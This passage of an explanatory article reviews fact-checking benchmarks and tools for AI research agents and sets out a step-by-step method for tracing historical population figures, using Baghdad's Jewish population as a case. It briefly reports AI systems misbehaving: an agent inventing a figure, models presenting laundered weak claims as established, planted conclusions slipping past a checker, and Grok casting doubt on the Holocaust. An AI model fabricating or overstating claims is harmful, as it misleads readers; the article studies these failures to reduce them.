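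Their labels for ordinary claims were probably more accurate than that. Apart from the planted errors, only 27 percent of the claims in the test were unsupported. A labeler who accepted every supported claim and caught 53 percent of the unsupported ones would be right about 87 percent of the time. But a 13 percent error rate in the labels is still too high to judge a checker that is right nine times in ten.

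### Letting a checker dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues therefore treated the experts' labels as a first draft that a checker could challenge:

- Experts label each claim on their own.
- A checker judges the same claims.
- Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
- An expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the checker's is stronger.
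- The accepted changes make a new version of the benchmark, and the checker gets its score from that version.

The researchers ran three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, without telling the students how reliable each one was. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80 percent after the first round and 90.9 percent after the third. In the first round, the students corrected 32 of their mistakes after seeing a checker's evidence, and abandoned only four right answers because a checker was wrong.

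In another 16 cases, the student and the checker were both wrong, and none of those errors was caught. Only a disagreement triggers a review, so if an expert and the checker both rely on the same bad page, the label stays unchanged.

The finished benchmark has 621 test claims. For scoring, the researchers counted a claim as either supported or unsupported:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it approved | Approved claims that were supported |
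|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

These figures imply that about 61 percent of the claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have beaten VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE. Those three judge small facts from snippets and tend to reject a claim when the search fails. The scoring also lowered their results, because one rejected fact made the whole sentence count as unsupported. If its mistakes are independent, a checker that recognizes 80 percent of true facts would approve only 41 percent of true sentences with four facts (0.8⁴).

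GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team reused as a checker, had the opposite fault. It approved nearly every supported claim but also more than three-quarters of the unsupported ones, a share calculated from the table.

DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarizes them, and then queries each document for details the summary left out. This last step should help with historical figures, because summaries tend to drop qualifiers such as "inside the walls." Even so, the GPT-5 version approved about a fifth of the unsupported claims. With GPT-4.1, checking cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3 percent.

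The comparison somewhat favors DeepFact-Eval, because it was the challenger in the second and third rounds and so helped revise the labels later used to score it. But it also came first on the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks. On ExpertQA, whose labels come from specialists, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. This is good evidence that the old labels contain many errors, but it can't establish how accurate the checker is. The team re-examined only disagreements, so it could not find cases where the label and the checker agreed but were both wrong. The experts could also use search engines and language models, and may have found the same pages as the checker.

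"Expert-verified" is therefore a weak guarantee by itself. It is much stronger if the benchmark gives a reason for each label, lets people dispute the labels, and includes some claims with known answers to test the experts. The DeepFact reports covered engineering, health, education and computer science. They did not cover history, where the evidence may be in an archive that neither the expert nor the checker can search.

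### Noticing a changed number

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could spot errors of different sizes. Other models created the errors by swapping names, changing numbers or inventing details in Wikipedia passages and question-and-answer data in English and Chinese. The tested models could answer that a text contained errors, that it didn't, or that they were uncertain, and an "uncertain" answer earned half a point.

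Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at about 85 percent in English. GPT-5.4 scored 71 percent, and a small Llama model scored 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Finding the altered words was harder. On a measure combining how many errors a model found and how many of its flags were correct, Gemini scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 43.

Averaged over all the models, the detection rate was 87.5 percent for obvious errors, 76.7 percent for moderate ones and 81.6 percent for subtle ones. Oddly, subtle errors were easier to detect than moderate ones, and one published example suggests why. In a passage about a popular song, the "subtle" version moves a date by one year, changes 29 weeks in the charts to 28, alters a record number by one digit, and adds a made-up magazine citation, among other changes. A model has to detect only one of these to classify the text as wrong, whereas in a report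 with a single altered population figure, it has to detect that specific error.

Qiu and colleagues don't report a separate score for numbers, so their results don't show whether models miss changed numbers more often than changed names. They did find that numbers and dates are among the details models most often get wrong when writing their own descriptions of people and things.

Web search improved average detection in a test of five Qwen models, and helped more than letting the models reason at length before answering. The weaker models gained most, but some still did worse with search than the best models did without it. Search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and weak models had trouble using them.

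The study also included descriptions of things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93 percent of the English ones and rejected only about 7 percent. "Uncertain" would be the right answer for an old figure with no traceable source, but a benchmark that awards it half a point gives developers a reason to avoid it.

This test counted every unaltered Wikipedia passage as correct, so a model that flagged a real mistake in one would have lost points.

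### Where Wikipedia contradicts itself

Such mistakes are fairly common. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, an agent that takes a fact from one article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. CLAIRE keeps searching even after it finds support for the fact, when an ordinary checker can stop.

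The Stanford team illustrates the difference with François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A checker that found the table first would approve the wrong date without looking further.

CLAIRE checked 700 random facts from the November 2024 English Wikipedia and flagged 44. People confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3 percent of the sample, conflicted with another article (margin of error 1.6 to 5 percent). This is a minimum, because CLAIRE must have missed some. Benchmarks for fact-checkers have the same problem. In FEVEROUS, which contains claims checked against Wikipedia's text and tables, 7.3 percent of the claims labeled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia.

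Of the 331 confirmed contradictions the team collected from important articles, 54.7 percent were numerical. In 23 percent of all cases the two numbers, often years, differed by one, and in 31.7 percent they differed by more. A program had first picked out facts that looked suspicious, so these cases aren't a random sample.

Semnani and colleagues also report that history had the highest "inconsistency rate" of any subject, at 17.7 percent. This figure is probably history's share of all the inconsistencies, rather than the share of history facts that are inconsistent. The chart behind it is captioned "Distribution of inconsistencies", and mathematics, which they call one of the most consistent subjects, has a figure of 5.6 percent, well above the 3.3 percent for Wikipedia as a whole. An agent that copied the sentence about history would probably get the denominator wrong while citing a Stanford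 paper as its source.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlights suspect claims and links to the conflicting article. Each spent half an hour on one article with the extension and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain might be smaller on an average page.

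One editor was annoyed by how often CLAIRE was wrong. It treats harmless differences as conflicts, for example when one article rounds a number or two articles describe different years. Even people can disagree about whether a population of 4.8 million on one page contradicts 5 million on another. Without human help, CLAIRE rated a contradicted fact as more suspect than a consistent one about 75 percent of the time on the team's test set, where chance would give 50. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

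For historical statistics, this kind of search could alert an agent to conflicting figures, such as those for Baghdad. It can't show which figure is right, and it finds no conflict when every page repeats the same mistake.

### Tests of historical knowledge

The best-known benchmark of historical knowledge is *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, from 2024. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues made it by turning part of Seshat, a databank about more than 600 past societies, into multiple-choice questions. Each question asks whether a society had a particular feature, such as writing, and whether historians know this from direct evidence or infer it.

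The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 percent on a measure that gives the four possible answers equal weight, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which counts every question equally, Llama 3.1 70B is marginally ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, and both score about 53 percent. All of these models are now old. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 survey, found that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models such as o3 on historical tasks.

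Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the benchmark's 36,000 data points. Research assistants coded the other 22,000 under supervision, and the team expects a full review to change fewer than 5 percent.

Seshat contains population figures. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a society with 12 million people from 100 to 150 CE and 14 million from 150 to 220. But the benchmark uses only the questions about presence and absence, so a model could do well on it without being able to give correct population figures.

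Later benchmarks test other skills. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on China's imperial examination system and found that even the strongest struggled with complex research questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses Polish school-leaving exams, and *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* has 414 questions on tasks such as interpreting sources. *Preserving Historical Truth*, which pairs factual and revisionist accounts of 500 contested events, is the most relevant to Grok's statements casting doubt on the Holocaust. The rate at which medium-sized models gave revisionist answers varied with the model, the country and the wording of the prompt.

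Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that models score much lower when questions are unlikely to have been in their training data, cover more than Western history, or require a written answer instead of a choice between options. A question about the Jewish share of Baghdad's population in 1908 falls outside Western history and requires a written answer, and it may also be missing from the training data.

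None of these benchmarks is designed to test historical population shares. The closest is the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which used statistics from roughly the past fifty years. It tested how models respond to a claimed number, not whether they can trace it to its source.

### The same web and the same copies

Suppose a checker receives the sentence "An Ottoman census in 1917 counted 80,000 Jews among Baghdad's 202,000 residents." A search brings up the COJS page, perhaps the newspaper article it copied, and other pages with the same numbers, so each part of the sentence has support. Lorimer's 39 percent looks like further confirmation, and the National Archives' figure of nearly 25 percent is for 1910, so it needn't count as a contradiction. Most checkers would pass the sentence, though a very good one might flag the census because British troops took the city in March 1917.

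Huang and colleagues told their experts to count a sentence as supported if at least one source backs all of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. This is reasonable for a new scientific result, which may appear in only one paper. But for an old statistic, the one source may be the page the agent copied it from. FActScore has the same problem because it checks claims against Wikipedia, so a figure taken from Wikipedia will always pass.

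Additional pages help only if they got the number independently. Suppose each of five pages has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 percent. If four of them copied the fifth, it is still 20 percent. A checker that counts pages without tracing where they got the number will treat the copies as independent.

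In the MisKnow-Agent experiment, a second agent that checked reports against the same pool of pages let many of the planted conclusions through. For the bad figures about Marenza, a checker with ordinary web search would probably do as follows:

| Figure in the report | What the search finds | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 31 percent Greek, which the agent invented | No page with that number | Unsupported, correctly |
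| 25 percent Greek, cited to a history of the harbour | Other pages with the number | Supported, though the citation is still wrong |
| Half Greek in 1904 | The consul's quarter, if his report is online | Contradicted, or supported if the search finds only copies of the error |
| 40 percent Greek in 1850, from travel sites | Six matching pages | Supported, though nobody can confirm it |

Automated fact-checkers are most useful against invented numbers, because an invented number usually appears in no other source. They do worst with unverified figures that have circulated for decades, which are the ones an agent is most likely to find.

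A checker should conclude that the evidence settles neither the 40 percent figure nor Baghdad's 80,000. Huang and colleagues have an "inconclusive" label for such cases, but their scoring merges it with "contradictory". A checker that called the 80,000 false would therefore score the same as one that called it unverified.

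## How to check a historical figure, step by step

Agreement between pages proves little, so a better way to check an old number is to trace it back to the people who counted and then test what they wrote down.

Population shares need this more than most figures do, because many places were late to count everyone. *דמוגרפיה* ("Demography"; Saadoun, 2023), a Hebrew chapter on Iraq's Jews, dates the country's first population census to 1947 and treats all earlier figures as estimates. Borders and categories also change. When a British member of parliament asked about Iraq's population in 1923, the minister listed Sunnis, Shiahs and 208,582 "non-Moslems", with no separate number for Jews (Hansard, 1923).

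A share also combines two uncertain numbers. If the numerator is 10 percent too high and the denominator 10 percent too low, the share comes out 22 percent too high. Governments often care about the result. The historian Haim Cohen, whom Saadoun quotes, rejected Iraq's official 1932 estimate of 72,783 Jews. He suspected that the government wanted its minorities to look small just before independence. A percentage is also easy to quote without explaining how someone calculated it.

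The claim that Baghdad was 20 percent Jewish in 1920, which rests on the British figures, makes a good test case.

### Write the claim in full

Before searching, the checker writes the claim as a sentence with a place, a date, a group and a denominator. In this case, the sentence is "In 1920, 50,000 of the 250,000 people of all religions in the Baghdad division were Jews." The division was a district that included the city, so the short version names the wrong area.

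Loose place names explain two of the discrepancies among Baghdad's figures. The British table, as Saadoun reproduces it, lists 50,000 Jews in the Baghdad division and 300 in Samarra, which was then a separate division. Samarra later belonged to Baghdad province, so the 50,300 that the Jewish Virtual Library gives for the province is almost certainly the sum of the two. Gat gives 77,542 for the city in 1947, but that is the total for the province. The census table lists 77,416 in Baghdad's own district and 126 in places such as Samarra and Tikrit.

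*NumTrace* (2026), a test of agents that read company filings, separately checks whether a number's digits match the source and whether the number refers to what the claim states. Calling 77,542 the city's population would pass the first check but fail the second. The record for this step should therefore include the number and the source's exact words for the area and the group.

### Follow the citations back

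The next step is to find the earliest text that gives the number. Saadoun's table comes from a 1965 book by Ben-Yaakov, which used the British figures, so the chapter is at least two steps from the people who counted. The checker writes down every source in this chain and marks the ones they opened. If the chain ends at a book nobody can find, the checker records its title and where they looked.

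Professional fact-checkers are good at the early part of this search. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of a few hundred. On a 0-to-2 scale for their conclusions about the splinter group's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most of the students thought the splinter group's site was the more reliable of the two.

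The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its logo, tone and references. The fact-checkers left almost at once to read about the organization on other sites, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the splinter group's page before searching for its name, and didn't return to the article for well over a minute.

A reader can use this method to decide whom to trust, but that is only part of checking a number. Someone who reads six travel sites about Marenza, the invented port, will find the same 40 percent on all of them. The reader also has to trace the figure back through the citations. Once that leads to a document, the historians' training in asking who made it and why becomes useful again. The study was also small, and its tasks were about organizations and their funding, not old statistics.

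Searching for an exact phrase in quotation marks also works for statistics. According to Stanford News (2017), even the historians and students who read laterally failed to do this. The best phrase to search for is usually the least rounded number nearby. "About 2.8 million" could match thousands of pages, but "2,849,282" leads to two answers given in the British parliament in the 1920s.

### Read how the source counted

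Those two answers show why the label on a figure is not enough to verify it. In February 1922, Winston Churchill, then minister for the colonies, told parliament that the total came from a "rough census" taken in 1920 (Hansard (1922)). About a year later, another minister gave the same total and attributed it simply to "a census". Gat attributes it to an official census, while Saadoun calls it a British estimate from 1919.

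The number of Jews in Baghdad looked like an estimate because it was so round, and the rest of the row supports this. All five religious groups are in whole thousands: 130,000 Sunnis, 54,000 Shias, 50,000 Jews, 15,000 Christians and 1,000 others. The row for Mosul, with 244,713 Sunnis and 7,635 Jews, may come from a count or from adding up estimates for many small places. "Rough census" may be a fair description of the whole table but too generous for the Baghdad row.

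A checker needs to know who did the counting, whether they visited households or asked local leaders, and whom they left out. An Ottoman register that listed men for taxation and military service, for example, can't give a total population without a correction. The checker then records the method in the source's own words, or writes "method unknown" if the source doesn't explain it, instead of guessing from the title.

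### Test the arithmetic

Old tables contain misprints, and software that turns scanned pages into text adds more errors. One digitised copy of the 1920 table lists 60,000 Jews in Baghdad division instead of 50,000. A reader who trusted that figure would calculate a Jewish share of 24 percent.

The row exposes the error. Its printed total is 250,000, so with *x* for the number of Jews:

130,000 + 54,000 + *x* + 15,000 + 1,000 = 250,000

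The four known groups add up to 200,000, so *x* must be 50,000. With 60,000 the row would come to 260,000.

By itself, this shows only that something in the row is wrong. The software could have misread the number of Sunnis or the total. The column for Jews shows which number is wrong. Baghdad and seven other divisions share a subtotal of 62,565. The other seven are 1,689, 300, 381, 6,000, 530, 1,065 and 2,600, which add up to 12,565. Subtracting that from the subtotal again leaves 50,000 for Baghdad. The row and the column are both off by 10,000, and the 60,000 is the only number that appears in both.

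The last step is to confirm the 50,000 and both totals on an image of the printed page. If the image shows 50,000, the software made the mistake. If it shows 60,000, the printer did, and anyone citing the table should mention the correction.

The same test finds three slips in the online text of Saadoun's copy:

| Division and group | Number in the copy | Row sum | Column sum | Number that fits both |
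|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diyala, Sunnis | 54,955 | 2 too high | 2 too high | 54,953 |
| Kut, Shias | 98,721 | 9 too high | 9 too high | 98,712 |
| Hilla, others | 8 | 20 too low | 20 too low | 28 |

In the row for Kut, somebody swapped the last two digits. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a gap of 9, 18 or 27 is a reason to look for a swap.

Figures in running text can also fail to add up. Gat gives a total of close to 17,700 Jews in southern Iraq in 1920, with 5,928 in Basra and 10,750 elsewhere, but those two figures add up to only 16,678. The British table lists 6,928 for Basra, which brings the sum to 17,678.

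This test finds errors in copying and calculation, but it can't show whether 50,000 was a good estimate, because guesses can also add up. The record of the check should include the sums, any gap, the corrected reading, and whether the checker has seen the page.

### Compare neighbouring dates

A figure should also be plausible given earlier and later figures for the same place. If a population was *P*₁ at one date and *P*₂ *t* years later, its average yearly growth rate was (*P*₂ ÷ *P*₁)^(1/*t*) − 1.

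Suppose one source gives Marenza 9,000 Greeks in 1904 and another gives 18,000 in 1910. Doubling in six years requires growth of 12.2 percent a year, since 2^(1/6) is 1.122. Births rarely exceed deaths by more than about 3 percent of a population per year. At 3 percent, 9,000 people would become about 10,750 by 1910, so about 7,250 Greeks would have had to move in, or about 1,200 a year. That might have happened, but it would have left traces in shipping records, newspapers and school records. If there are none, the two figures probably cover different areas, use different definitions of "Greek", or contain a mistake.

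Iraq's official totals fail this test. They put the population at 2,849,282 in 1920 and, by a new estimate, 2,857,077 in 1932, which means almost no growth in 12 years. The 1947 total was about 4.8 million, which would require growth of 3.5 percent a year since 1932. At least one of the three totals must be far from the true figure. The provincial figures in *Iraq and the Persian Gulf*, the British naval handbook of 1944, also look implausible. According to them, Baghdad province grew from 499,000 people in 1935 to 927,000 in 1943, or 8 percent a year, while Diwaniya province shrank from 416,000 to 292,000. The handbook warns readers to treat all its population statistics with great caution.

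Sometimes the test undermines a historical explanation as well as a number. Gat writes that the Jewish population of southern Iraq outside Basra fell from 10,750 in 1920 to 5,473 in 1947 because people moved away. But the 1920 figure includes 6,530 Jews in Diwaniya and neighbouring Shamiya, and 6,000 of those come from a single round number that Saadoun considers exaggerated. The 1947 census counted 825 Jews in the same area. Without this area, the Jewish population of the rest of the south grew from 4,225 to 4,648. Some Jews surely did move away, since the province of Amara lost more than a quarter of its Jews, but the overall decline depends on the 6,000, which looks like the least reliable figure.

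The figures for both dates have to cover the same territory. Gat also reports that the number of Jews in the north rose by about half, from 13,835 to 19,755. The first figure matches the British table only if it excludes the Sulaimaniya division, which had 1,000 Jews, but the second must include it. Counting the division at both dates reduces the increase from 43 percent to about 33 percent.

A figure can also be checked against a different kind of record from a nearby date. Cohen compared the 1947 census total of 118,000 Jews with later migration figures. About 123,500 Iraqi-born Jews moved to Israel between 1948 and 1951, several thousand went elsewhere, and about 6,000 remained, which suggests a population of about 135,000 at the end of 1951 had nobody emigrated. Working back from that, he estimated the 1947 population at about 125,000, so even a real census seems to have missed about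 one in 18 Jews.

Record the growth rate for each pair of dates and the event that could explain it, or that you found none.

### Count independent origins

Counting how many sources agree is useful only after the previous steps. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to trace each page to its "evidence root", the measurement, interview or dataset that its support comes from. A page that only summarizes other pages adds no root. Under the formal rule in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), two sources are independent only if each has at least one known root and they share none, so a page whose origin nobody can find doesn't count as a second source.

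Figures that look independent can come from the same source. Cohen gives an estimate from the British occupation of 86,488 Jews among 2,694,282 people. It comes from the same British table as the 87,488 among 2,849,282, but omits the row for Sulaimaniya. The differences between the two estimates are exactly 1,000 Jews and 155,000 people, which are the table's figures for Sulaimaniya.

When citations are missing, errors can reveal who copied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) calculated how strong this evidence is in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Suppose two web pages each get a fact right 80 percent of the time, and every fact has ten equally likely wrong values. If one page copies the other, it takes 80 percent of its facts from that page and finds the rest independently.

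If two independent pages are each right 80 percent of the time, both give the true value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one page copies from the other, there is a 0.8 chance that it copied this fact, in which case both are right 80 percent of the time, and a 0.2 chance that it found the fact independently. The probability that both are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768.

For a false value, each independent page has a 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 chance of giving any particular wrong answer. The chance that both give the same one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.004. With copying, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.1608. Dividing the probability with copying by the probability without it shows how much each observation should change a reader's mind:

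| The two pages give | If independent | If one copies | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | copying, by 1.2 to 1 |
| the same false value | 0.004 | 0.1608 | copying, by 40 to 1 |
| different values | 0.356 | 0.0712 | independence, by 5 to 1 |

Independent pages often agree on correct facts, so such agreement is only weak evidence of copying. About 20 shared correct facts are as strong evidence as one shared error. Disagreements are evidence against copying. If two pages share one error but differ on two other facts, the evidence favours copying by only 1.6 to 1 (40 ÷ 25).

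In a real example, the religious groups in Iraq's 1920 table add up to 2,849,282, which matches the total in Hansard, but Gat and Saadoun both print 2,849,283. Two historians adding the table separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so both probably relied on one faulty copy. Tables that give the American population of 1860 as 31,183,582 likewise appear to share a source.

The ratio of 40 to 1 assumes that the ten wrong values are equally likely, but in practice some mistakes are more common than others. For example, two programs can independently misread a smudged 5 as a 6. If only one wrong value were possible, a shared error would favour copying by 4 to 1. The strongest evidence of copying is therefore an unusual error that two sources are unlikely to make independently. The test also requires knowing which value is false. Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating the true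 values and estimating the copying until the estimates stop changing. Someone checking a table can often use its totals to identify the false value.

Copies should then lose most of their weight. If a copier takes 80 percent of its facts from elsewhere, there is a 20 percent chance that it found any given fact itself, so it gets 0.2 of a vote. Three matching pages, two of them copied from the third, count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 votes instead of 3. In an example with five lists of researchers' employers, three of which shared errors through copying, a simple majority vote gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Discounting the copies left one mistake, and also weighting the lists by accuracy corrected it.

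Comparing the wording of two pages will not always reveal that they share a source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Their text-matching program caught 92 percent of the reprints they had lightly edited, but none of the articles that language models had reworded. Comparing the names in each article worked much better on the reworded ones, since a copy rarely introduces new people or places, but it recognized only 17 percent of naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source. A page that is worded differently but adds no new details is therefore probably a copy, and even one that adds details may have taken its number from the same source.

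Record the number of known roots and list the pages under each. The 20 percent figure has one root, however many pages repeat it.

### Choose the wording

A check should end in a single figure with its source, a range, or a statement that the figure is not established. Any of these can be a good result.

| What the check found | How to write it |
|---|---|
| One documented estimate | A rough British census of 1920 put 50,000 Jews in the Baghdad division, about a fifth of its people. |
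| Independent sources that disagree | Estimates of the Greek share of Marenza run from 20 percent, in a tax register of 1899, to 25 percent, in a consul's report of 1904. |
| A named source that nobody has opened | A blog post credits the figure to an Ottoman yearbook, which remains unidentified. |
| No traceable origin | Several travel sites give 40 percent for 1850, but none names a source, and the share in that year is not established. |

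The first example uses "about a fifth" rather than "20.0 percent" because the table isn't precise enough to support the decimal. If officials rounded the number of Jews to the nearest 5,000 and the total to the nearest 10,000, the true share could be anywhere from 18.6 to 21.4 percent, even if their estimates were otherwise perfect.

Each end of a range needs its own source. Without those sources, readers can't tell whether "20 to 25 percent" reflects two observers who disagreed or one writer's uncertainty. Averaging the ends hides the disagreement and creates a number that no source contains. Adding "approximately" to an untraceable figure doesn't help either, because it suggests a small error around a known value.

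### Instructions for an agent

An agent can do most of this work, but it has to carry its conclusions through to the final report. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of pages about invented places and people. Every page in a set depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented that source's claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of cases. In a stricter test, all the pages had the same neutral style, and only the citations between them changed. Only three models, GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8, became much more cautious when the pages shared one origin.

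Models didn't always use information about a claim's origin, even when they had it. Asked directly, GPT-4o recognized 97 of 100 weak cases. But when it answered from its own written summary, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced that number to 3. When a stronger model supplied correct verdicts, four cheaper models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. But they also followed wrong verdicts, accepting 159 of 164 weak claims that were wrongly labeled as having independent sources.

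The verdict on a historical figure should therefore travel with it as a fixed label. Instructions for an agent could read:

- Write the claim with its place, date, group and denominator before searching. Take the numerator and denominator from the same table if you can.
- Open the source that each page cites, and continue until you reach the people who counted or a source you can't open. Never cite a source you haven't read.
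- Save the sentence or table row word for word, with its headings and footnotes.
- Note how the source counted. Don't write "census" unless the source describes one.
- Add up the rows and columns and recalculate every percentage. Check any correction against an image of the page.
- Find the nearest earlier and later figures for the same area, and calculate the yearly growth.
- Group the pages by origin and keep one page from each group. A page of unknown origin adds no support.
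- Attach a label to the figure: "count", "estimate", "range" or "not established", with the number of independent origins. Copy it unchanged into every later note.
- Reopen the source before writing the final sentence, and make the wording match the label.
- If you reach the search limit first, write "not established" and say what you looked for.

The rule about unread sources comes from *DUET* (2026), which also instructs agents to call a figure "confirmed" only if they have read it in a primary text. When Metales and colleagues kept only one page per origin for the small model phi4, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent. Just telling phi4 that the copies had one source made no significant difference.

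Nobody has tested all of these steps together. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation, then to the cited passage, and then checks whether the source is reliable. Jiao and colleagues gave their models pages with visible citations, but many web pages with old statistics cite nothing.

### What a reviewer should check, and at what cost

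A person reviewing an agent's report can catch many errors in a few minutes per figure:

- Does the cited page give this number for this place, date and group?
- Who counted or estimated it, and does the sentence name them?
- Do both halves of the percentage come from one source, and does the division work?
- If the report says that sources agree, do they have different origins?
- Would the paragraph still make its point if the figure were half as large, or twice as large?

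A full check takes much longer than the short list. Suppose a full check takes an hour and the short list takes three minutes. For a report with 40 historical figures, checking every figure fully would take 40 hours. Using the short list on 37 figures and the full procedure on the other three would take just under five hours. An agent works faster, but its searches cost money, and Onweller and colleagues found that reports became less faithful to their sources as agents searched more.

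Skill makes checking faster. Wineburg and McGrew's paper on their Stanford study reports that fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions than historians and students "in a fraction of the time". An article by Digital Promise, an education organization, describes the fact-checkers as slower to reach their conclusions. Digital Promise may have confused the total time with the time for one part of the work, since the article also mentions that fact-checkers spent longer choosing among search results. That extra time is worthwhile if it leads directly to a page that names its source.

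The full check should go to figures that a conclusion depends on, especially shares of ethnic or religious groups whose size people still dispute. It also suits figures from before a country's first census, precise numbers with no stated method, and figures for which a quick search finds several different answers. A figure from a modern census table that the agent has opened usually needs only the short list, but the denominator still has to fit the argument, as it did for American slaveholders.

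When a figure is only background, the easiest fix is often to remove the number. "Baghdad had a large Jewish community" is true whether the share was 20 percent or 40 percent, and a report on the city's trade may not need to be more exact.
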